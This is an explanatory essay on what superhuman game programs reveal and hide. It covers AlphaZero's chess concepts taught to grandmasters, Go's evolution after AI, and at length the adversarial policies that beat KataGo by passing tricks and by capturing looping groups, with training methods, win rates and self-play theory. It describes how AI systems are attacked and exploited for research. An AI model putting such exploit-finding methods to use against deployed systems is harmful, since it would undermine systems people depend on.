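In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here. The grandmaster also missed AlphaZero's plan in a second puzzle on this concept, and described part of it as "not natural".

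If the grandmasters' improvement was real, they must have learned something about what to look for, because studying a dozen puzzles could not have given them AlphaZero's speed of calculation. The study is therefore better evidence of new knowledge than any number of wins against humans would be.

But the study is very small. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than reported.

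The later puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. Or the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with top players because they already look for unusual ideas. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters, and they describe the human study as a proof of concept.

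### How human Go has changed

Many more people have learned from Go programs. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews several studies of this effect. The quality of human moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved more than older ones.

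The best evidence that the programs caused players to improve comes from South Korean players on military service, who had no access to them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The researchers also found that novel moves became more common, and that this was associated with better decisions.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, by Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), measures *strategic tension*, which is how much the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on one another. The researchers use KataGo to predict who will own each point, add a stone at random, and record which groups and contested areas change together. They repeat this many times and summarise all the links in one number, which is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board.

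In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension was roughly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. It is now close to the level at which Leela Zero, a self-play Go program, plays. General improvement among professionals is unlikely to explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs become stronger. Humans still handle this complexity less well than programs do, and they make more errors as unresolved fights accumulate.

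The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but the timing alone doesn't show that these programs caused it. The later peak fits better with an influence from AlphaGo and its successors.

Superhuman AI changed human Go openings less than many players expected. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, and the disruption was much smaller than the burst of experimentation in the early 20th century.

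Beheim treats Go programs that learned without human games as a natural experiment. The programs largely converged on human openings, though they could have shown that these were mostly wrong. Most of his analysis concerns the first two moves, so it would miss many of the changes to joseki (standard corner sequences) that Silver describes. Self-play seems to have confirmed the broad outline of human openings while revising the moves that follow.

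### How large the margin is

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Elo ratings imply that the best programs would win almost every even game against any human, which seems to support him. Handicap games give a better idea of the size of the gap, because ratings reflect how often a player wins, not by how much.

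In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. The South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* reported on each game. Shin resigned the first after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves, taking the match 2–1 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

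This handicap gives Black a lead of roughly 21 points if White also gives up komi, as is usual in handicap games. Komi of about 7 points makes up for moving second, so having the next move rather than leaving it to the opponent is worth about twice that, or 14 points. Two handicap stones give Black one extra move, which adds about 14 points to the 7 Black gains from the missing komi.

On these assumptions, KataGo recovered about 16 points in the second game and 10 in the third, or roughly a tenth of a point per move it played. An advantage that small can decide nearly every even game because it accumulates over more than a hundred moves. The estimate is crude because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety, and one who is behind may take risks.

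Three games are also too few to estimate precisely how often Shin would win. Two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. The playing conditions matter as well, because the time limits were unequal and KataGo is stronger on faster hardware, which lets it examine more positions per move.

Shin also used a long, well-known opening sequence to shrink the contested part of the board. This left KataGo less room to make up the handicap and kept more of the game within what humans know. With the handicap, the best human player could compete with KataGo by playing well across the whole board. Much weaker players have beaten KataGo without a handicap by using looping groups of stones that it misjudges, but Shin did not rely on this.

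## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program plays ordinary Go about as well as a beginner, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. By studying this program, human players learned to use looping groups of stones to beat KataGo themselves.

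The researchers picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it had already played millions of self-play games against an opponent that played to win. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited these weaknesses.

The *adversary*, the program that learned to beat KataGo, could only place stones or pass, like any Go player. The *victim*, KataGo, was frozen, so its network stayed the same from game to game, as it does in most released programs. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but not to use the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

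"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" reports the compute used for the attack as well as the win rate, because otherwise training KataGo for longer would have counted as an attack. It also tests whether the results are *non-transitive*, meaning that the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. That pattern would mean that the adversary was exploiting a particular weakness.

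### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary using most of AlphaZero's training loop, but had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The tree search also had to change, because AlphaZero's search predicts both sides' moves with one network, which would have mispredicted KataGo's replies. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. On the adversary's own turns, the search chooses moves by much the same rule as AlphaZero's.

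This makes the search favour traps. Suppose the adversary can threaten a large group, KataGo has only one reply that saves it, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of, say, 2 percent. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so its visits would shift to the saving move and it would rate the threat as useless. The adversary's search follows the saving move only about 2 percent of the time, so it still rates the threat as excellent. The threat would be a wasted move against a competent human, who would find the reply.

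The prediction is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. If the adversary makes 600 visits and KataGo makes 4,096, a single move requires about 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues mostly used the version that needs less computation, although it sometimes made the adversary lose a game. They examined five positions in which the adversary had made a mistake that gave up a certain win against KataGo at a million visits. Simulating 10 of KataGo's visits corrected the mistake in two of the positions, and simulating 100,000 corrected it in all five.

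The adversary's network started with random weights, partly to encourage it to explore unusual ways of playing. It was also far smaller than KataGo's, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation. A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so at first the adversary would have learned very little from wins and losses alone. But it was also trained, like KataGo, to predict the score and who would own each point, and it could learn these from lost games.

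The researchers made the early games winnable by using a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult opponents. KataGo's developers have published versions of the network from throughout its training. The adversary first played an early version and moved on to a later one each time its win rate passed 50 percent. For the second attack described below, the researchers then increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move, and raised the threshold to 75 percent.

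### Winning by passing

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, which plays like a weak professional. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary's training used about 0.13 percent as much computation.

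The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over almost everything else. It also leaves a few stones inside KataGo's area. A human would regard these stones as lost, but KataGo has not captured them. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the uncaptured stones cancel much of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner contains no enemy stones and counts in full.

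In 250 test games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, and predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average. In fact, it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. KataGo's network was typically wrong about the final score by about 223 points, while the adversary's much smaller network, which had trained on games like these, was typically wrong by less than two. A neural network could therefore predict the outcome easily if its training included such positions.

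Very crude opponents had some success against KataGo when it played without search. A hand-written program that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White. An older version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, lost every game to a program that chose its moves at random. None of these attacks worked well once KataGo made at least four search visits per move.

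The trained adversary was only slightly harder to stop. Its win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo made eight visits, although it reached 88 percent with the more faithful simulation of KataGo's search. At 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo.

### Was the passing attack only a scoring trick?

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* objected that the attack relied on technicalities of computer Go, and that KataGo would have won under the rules people use. The commenter is right about human games, in which the players would remove the stray stones before counting.

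Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained with and was using in these games. KataGo's network receives the current rules as part of its input, and the rule set used in the experiment was at least as common in training as any other. David Wu put its share at a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 percent counting rule sets with small, irrelevant differences. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass when a human would, but the researchers had turned them off.

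KataGo therefore made a real and very large mistake in the game it was playing. The objection still makes the attack less important in practice, because this kind of loss would never happen in games against KataGo under human rules.

The researchers then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost every game against the patched version, which was only slightly weaker in normal play, winning 46 percent of games against the unpatched program. But the patch introduced a new weakness in some positions where whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both should pass. The patched KataGo had to move, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

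### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched KataGo, and the adversary eventually learned to win by capturing a *cyclic group*, a connected chain of KataGo's stones that forms a loop around other stones. These wins do not depend on scoring conventions, because the adversary removes the captured stones from the board.

An expert player on the team analysed one such game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. A strong player would consider this group dead. The adversary made most of its other moves near the edge and left the centre to KataGo.

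KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around the small group. Starting at move 74, the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside, which took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189 and won by a huge margin. The move it needed was straightforward, and a person with a few months' experience might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary made the ring's capture unavoidable at move 189. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

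In games like this one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

| Attack | Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
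| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Cyclic | KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Cyclic | KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary made 600 visits per move in all the cyclic games in the table. It played only 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits per move, so its true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. To finish these games in reasonable time, the researchers split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less effective. Even so, 10 million visits would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

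The games tend to end in large wins or large losses. In the games against KataGo at 10 million visits posted on the project's web page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has little left if the capture fails.

Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the cyclic adversary lost. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but made another move and let KataGo escape. Some of these mistakes came from the low-compute simulation, which modeled KataGo without search and so predicted that it would not defend.

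Training the cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It needed about a million games, less than 2 percent of the number KataGo had played, but the later games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched deeply in them. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's training compute, already beat the patched KataGo 94 percent of the time at 4,096 visits.

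### How far more search helps

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by capturing large groups, many of them not rings, that had almost run out of liberties. KataGo could usually save these groups until the move before the capture, so a modest search was enough to avoid the loss. The adversary switched mainly to rings at around 270 million steps, but it didn't consistently beat KataGo at 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million. By then, KataGo's groups were beyond saving several moves before the capture.

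More search improves KataGo's play in these positions. The team's expert chose ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo's search preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

Training the adversary against stronger searches then made its traps deeper. In 25 wins against KataGo at the lower level of search, an average of 6.4 moves separated KataGo's last chance from the capture. In 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. More search delays the failure, but it takes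 too much computation to be practical as the only defence.

### Why losing to beginners matters

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. *Human games*, another part of the project's website, records two wins over the passing adversary, each by more than 250 points. The team later let the public play the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 games.

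In these games, the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it modeled its human opponents poorly. A better model might have helped, but the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo, and Wang and colleagues expect that it would not have done much better against people even with a better one.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's losses to amateurs rule out the possibility that the researchers had just found a way to train a strong Go player with less compute, since a player stronger than KataGo would also beat beginners.

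A single Elo rating cannot describe the adversary, which gets a beginner's results against people but wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating is about 4,500 at 512 visits and higher at 4,096, so the adversary's results against it would imply a rating above 5,100, more than 1,200 points above the best human.

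The match results also give a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, since a better adversary might win even more often. White received 6.5 points of komi in these games, so ties were impossible, and two perfect players who alternated colours would each win half of their games. If the 1,000 games were evenly split by colour, the adversary's 97.3 percent win rate was about 47 percentage points above that half, out of a possible 50.

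### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs that had learned through self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat programs at this level. The adversary was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

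The attack worked much better when a person carried it out. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records and played without help from a computer. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one loss, according to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

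Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and then nine handicap stones. Nine stones would normally decide the game in the bot's favor, and they made the attack slightly harder because they surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, the bot still had several easy ways to save its ring, but it used none of them and resigned after move 227.

Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. They could do this because the attack is a general plan that doesn't require an exact sequence of moves. The attacker builds a small group for the program to surround, then encloses the program's ring of stones and makes its capture certain before the program defends it. The attacker also has to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game.

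### Does access to the network make the attack unfair?

The adversary could look up KataGo's likely replies during a game, which an ordinary opponent can't do. This access made KataGo's weakness easier to find and exploit, but did not create it. A perfect Go strategy would still win from any winning position even if the opponent could predict every move. Pelrine also won without access to any program's network during play.

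Access mattered more for discovering the attack. The adversary needed about a million games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network throughout. A developer who kept a program private and limited queries would make this kind of training much harder. But an attacker could still develop a strategy against a public program and try it on a private one, as Pelrine did with bots whose networks were unavailable. Wang and colleagues also note that many people can run their own copy of a commercial program, which would give them the access needed for training.

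### Similar attacks in other games

The Go attack built on an earlier experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that controlled humanoid bodies in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. The victims had trained through self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for less than 3 percent as many time steps as its victim. It could only observe how the victim acted and had no access to the victim's network, whereas the attack on KataGo required more access.

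In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary, playing the blocker, fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner would then fall over without being touched, and the adversary won 86 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner now won 99 percent of its contests with the adversary, which had been winning through what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it. With the position hidden, the runner did worse against normal blockers.

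Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 percent of the time against the same runner, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to defeat it. The runner failed against a blocker that had trained to find the particular postures that disrupted it.

The attack was less reliable in sumo, where the adversary would lose immediately if it fell, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of contests, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of contests against two others, fewer than normal opponents did. These victims were also much less capable than humans, and a small error in controlling a body can make it fall. The Go results show more because KataGo is superhuman and had many moves in which to correct its mistake.

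Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked a private replica of AlphaZero at Go, using methods similar to those of Wang and colleagues. Their adversary's search also consulted the victim's network, and their curriculum gradually increased the victim's search. The adversary won 90 percent of games against the replica without search and 65 percent when the replica searched with 800 visits. The replica had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of results, with estimates ranging from a place among the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. Together, the two studies make it less likely that the problem is peculiar to KataGo, but they do not establish that both programs had the same weakness.

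Some other attacks give the attacker powers that no opponent would have. Wang and colleagues describe work by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to the board. These moves barely changed KataGo's evaluation of who was winning at 800 visits. But an attacker who could choose the other side's moves could win more easily, for example by making that side resign.

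An attacker can also choose the starting position. Wang and colleagues built one by hand in which Black can always win by connecting several groups, answering each of White's attempts to cut them apart. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 percent of the games.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that automatically searches for such positions in a football simulator with eleven players on each side. It targeted TiZero, which had learned through self-play, a hand-designed series of training tasks and extra rewards for useful behaviour. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes how the method divides the pitch into 160 areas by ball position. It repeatedly alters the starting situation in each area and keeps the changes that make TiZero do worse relative to other players in the same situation.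 The search found errors including running offside and scoring own goals.

MADRID is useful for finding a wide range of mistakes, whereas an adversary that wins with one trick isn't rewarded for finding another. But an opponent may be unable to bring about the situations MADRID finds. In the Go attacks, the adversary had to reach the decisive position from an empty board through legal moves, while KataGo was free to avoid it at every turn.

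*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that changes the game itself. In small poker games, the attacker deletes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. In the largest version, a neural network trained through self-play lost an average of 0.09 per hand normally, 0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker selected them, about 4.8 times the loss from random removal. Losing actions is a serious danger for a system whose controls can fail or whose permissions can change, but it is weaker evidence of a gap in self-play, because even a perfect poker player may lose money if someone else takes away its best actions.

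## Why self-play left these weaknesses

Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found and removed most of the easy tricks against KataGo. To explain why it missed the looping groups, researchers have looked at game theory, the rarity of such groups, and the design of the neural network.

### What exploitability measures

A best response to a strategy is the play that does best against it. *Approximate Exploitability* defines how exploitable a strategy π is as

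v* − v(π, b(π))

Here b(π) is the best response to π, v(π, b(π)) is the average result π gets against it, and v* is the result π's side would get if both sides played perfectly. In a game with two different roles, such as Black and White in Go, exploitability is averaged over both roles.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, so their exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 per round to paper. Only a player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

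Exploitability is a cruder measure in Go, which has no chance and no hidden information. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, exploitability shows only whether an opponent who knows all of its moves can force a win. By this measure, a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. *Approximate Exploitability* suggests also measuring how hard it is to learn the exploit, so how much training the attacks on KataGo needed matters as well as how often they won.

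### Rock-paper-scissors and the promise of self-play

Suppose a player trains each new version of itself to beat only the version before it. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, but the player's exploitability stays at 1.

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Yuanhao Wang (2025) shows that when both players use it in rock-paper-scissors, each plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After k full cycles, or 9k² rounds, each player has played rock 3k² − 2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k² + 2k times.

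| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, so the player's average strategy becomes hard to exploit, but the current move never settles. After 900 rounds, the player chooses rock 61 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could win every one of those rounds.

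Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) adapts fictitious play to machine learning, using a variant that allows approximate best responses and has similar guarantees. Self-play provably leads to unexploitable play in this sense.

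The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. In rock-paper-scissors, reducing exploitability tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Yuanhao Wang constructed a game with ten strategies per player in which it takes about a thousand times as many. The classical proof gives a much weaker bound for games of that size, a factor of 10¹⁸. Real games also have far more than ten strategies, where a strategy means a complete plan for every position. Noughts and crosses has over 10⁵⁶⁷, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020).

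### Where AlphaZero-style training departs from the theory

AlphaZero plays against its latest network, whereas in fictitious play each new version is a best response to the average of all past versions. The program people use afterwards is also a network from late in training, not an average. A true best response would use any winning plan, however strange, but AlphaZero's training only shifts the network towards the moves its own search selects.

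The first two differences matter less in Go than in rock-paper-scissors, because perfect Go does not require randomness. Responding to the latest version would be enough if each new version chose the best reply in every position, including those neither side would reach. The first new version would play correctly in all positions one move from the end of the game. The second would also play correctly two moves from the end, because its opponent, the first version, would play the last move correctly. Superko prevents endless games, so repeating this process would eventually produce perfect play from the empty board.

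AlphaZero does not meet the "every possible position" condition. Its training corrects the network only in positions that occur in its games, and relies on generalisation for the rest. In Go, the gap in the theory therefore arises largely because self-play misses some positions and visits others too rarely.

A network can also forget what it learned earlier in training. The AlphaZero replica in *Approximate Exploitability* lost by passing when it was behind on score, much as KataGo did. The researchers' best guess was that the replica had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that they were losing positions.

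The KataGo experiments offer a rough test of whether later versions forgot something that earlier ones knew. As the adversary learned to capture the large groups of later versions, its win rate against one early version fell. The Go expert who studied the games for Wang and colleagues thought that the early version made more defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save the group. The expert did not think that it understood the threat any better than the later versions did.

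### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that if each version beats the one before, the newest version also beats all earlier ones. This is false in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

They prove that any two-player zero-sum game between trained programs is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let φ(v, w) be the chance that program v beats program w, minus one half. The transitive part of φ is the difference between the two programs' ratings, f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, each program's advantages over some opponents exactly cancel its disadvantages against others.

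KataGo's φ is −0.473 against the cyclic adversary and 0.5 against a human amateur, assuming it always beats the amateur. KataGo's rating is its average φ over all three players, including itself, which is 0.009. If the amateur always beats the adversary, the amateur's rating is 0 and the adversary's is −0.009. These ratings account for almost none of the results, so the game between these three players is almost entirely cyclic.

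The answer changes if a hundred ordinary players who always lose to KataGo join the group. KataGo's rating rises to nearly 0.5, and the adversary's win becomes one odd result among thousands. How transitive a game appears depends on who is playing it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems useless may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, just as rock would seem useless to someone who had seen only rock and paper.

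Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play in Colonel Blotto, a highly non-transitive game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. Methods that trained against a population of players did much better than self-play.

Czarnecki and colleagues accept that real games contain enormous cycles but argue that the cycles mostly involve mediocre players. They compare a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among players at each level. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play.

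The proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies shows why such cycles can be harmless. In the proof, each player first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players then look up who should win in a table, and the chosen loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any cycle, but nobody trying to win would play this way.

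To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues produced about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying the depth and random choices of standard search programs. They found the mixture of players that forms a Nash equilibrium, removed those players as a group, and repeated this with the rest. Large groups indicate a lot of cycling. The groups were largest at middling skill in the real games they tested, but their Go board was only 3×3. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) between people, with the most cycling at middle ratings.

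If cycles fade with skill, matches involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against this, because their adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

The result shows that KataGo is much further from the tip of the spinning top than its record against humans suggested. It does not refute the theory, since there can be no cycle above perfect play. In the simplest version of the theory, skill comes in layers, and every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. Players who form a cycle must all be in the same layer, because no player can lose to someone in a lower layer. KataGo, professionals, amateurs and the adversary form a cycle, so this version puts them all in one layer. A layer that broad makes the theory of little use for predicting whether a superhuman program can lose to weak opponents.

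The samples that support the theory also contain few players like the adversary. People and standard search programs try to play well against everyone, while the adversary trained for a million games to beat one program. Czarnecki and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that cycles may affect learning algorithms more than humans, because an algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is otherwise very weak.

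Game theory therefore explains why self-play comes with no guarantee, but it doesn't predict which weakness will remain. The training of these programs also didn't look like rock-paper-scissors, since AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly instead of cycling. Something else must explain why KataGo's blind spot involves loops.

### A rule that works for ordinary groups

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the network learned to judge groups by rules that work almost everywhere in self-play but fail on loops. He gave Go Magic an example involving eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Some eyes are *false*, meaning the opponent can eventually force the group's owner to fill them in. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it.

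The rule works because a false eye usually joins two sets of stones that have no other connection. The opponent can surround one set until the eye is its last liberty, and the owner then has to fill the eye to save those stones.

The rule fails for a shape called the *two-headed dragon*. Two chains of stones form a ring and meet only at two empty points, which are the eyes. The opponent controls enough diagonal points to make both eyes look false. But each chain touches both eyes, so each has two liberties that the opponent cannot fill, and the whole ring is alive.

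People also find this shape confusing at first, but Wu says they usually understand it soon after someone explains it. The network depends much more on its training data than people do, and looping groups are very rare in that data. It applies what it learned from ordinary groups to looping ones and gets the wrong result.

Wang and colleagues report a more specific version of Wu's hypothesis, in which the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a chain with two ends, this gives the right total. In a ring, the information can return to its starting point, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. A ring with four liberties would seem to have eight after a second lap and twelve after a third, so a group in serious danger would look completely safe.

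A simple miscount of liberties in the current position is unlikely to be the whole problem, because KataGo also receives liberty counts from a separate hand-written routine. But the network still has to predict how a fight will develop over the next several moves, and it could make a similar error there.

Rarity also can't explain every weakness of Go programs, because some common patterns seem to be hard for their networks to learn. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are long chains of forced captures. Yet Go networks struggle to tell whether a ladder will work, sometimes even with thousands of visits per move, and KataGo relies on another hand-written routine to read them. Part of the difficulty may be that a ladder can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

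### How self-play confirms its own mistakes

Looping groups are rare in self-play, but the larger problem is that the few examples can mislead the network. The same network evaluates the group for both sides. If it wrongly rates the group as safe, neither side plays moves to protect or surround it, so the group survives and its owner usually wins.

As an invented example, suppose self-play produces 1,000 games with a ring that the opponent could capture by force. The opponent attacks the ring in ten of these games and wins them, and the ring's owner wins the other 990. The owner's average result is (990 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.98, so training pushes the value estimate towards 0.98. If the opponent played perfectly, the correct value would be −1.

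All 1,000 games were scored correctly under the rules, and 0.98 accurately predicts the results when this network plays both sides. The training loss would therefore be low for these positions, and more games like these would only make the network's prediction more confident. The network would learn the true value only from games in which a player attacked the rings.

AlphaZero-style training includes random moves and noise in the search, but a single unusual move won't reveal this mistake. In the game described earlier, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring. Each of those moves looks wasted until the capture is close, so a search that tries one will normally reject it.

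The AlphaZero replica's passing mistake shows a similar feedback loop. Its network gave passing such a low probability that passing did not enter the search until the very end of the game. The value network then rated passing as a certain win, although it was a loss. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a win and 0 is a loss, but by then passing had received so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

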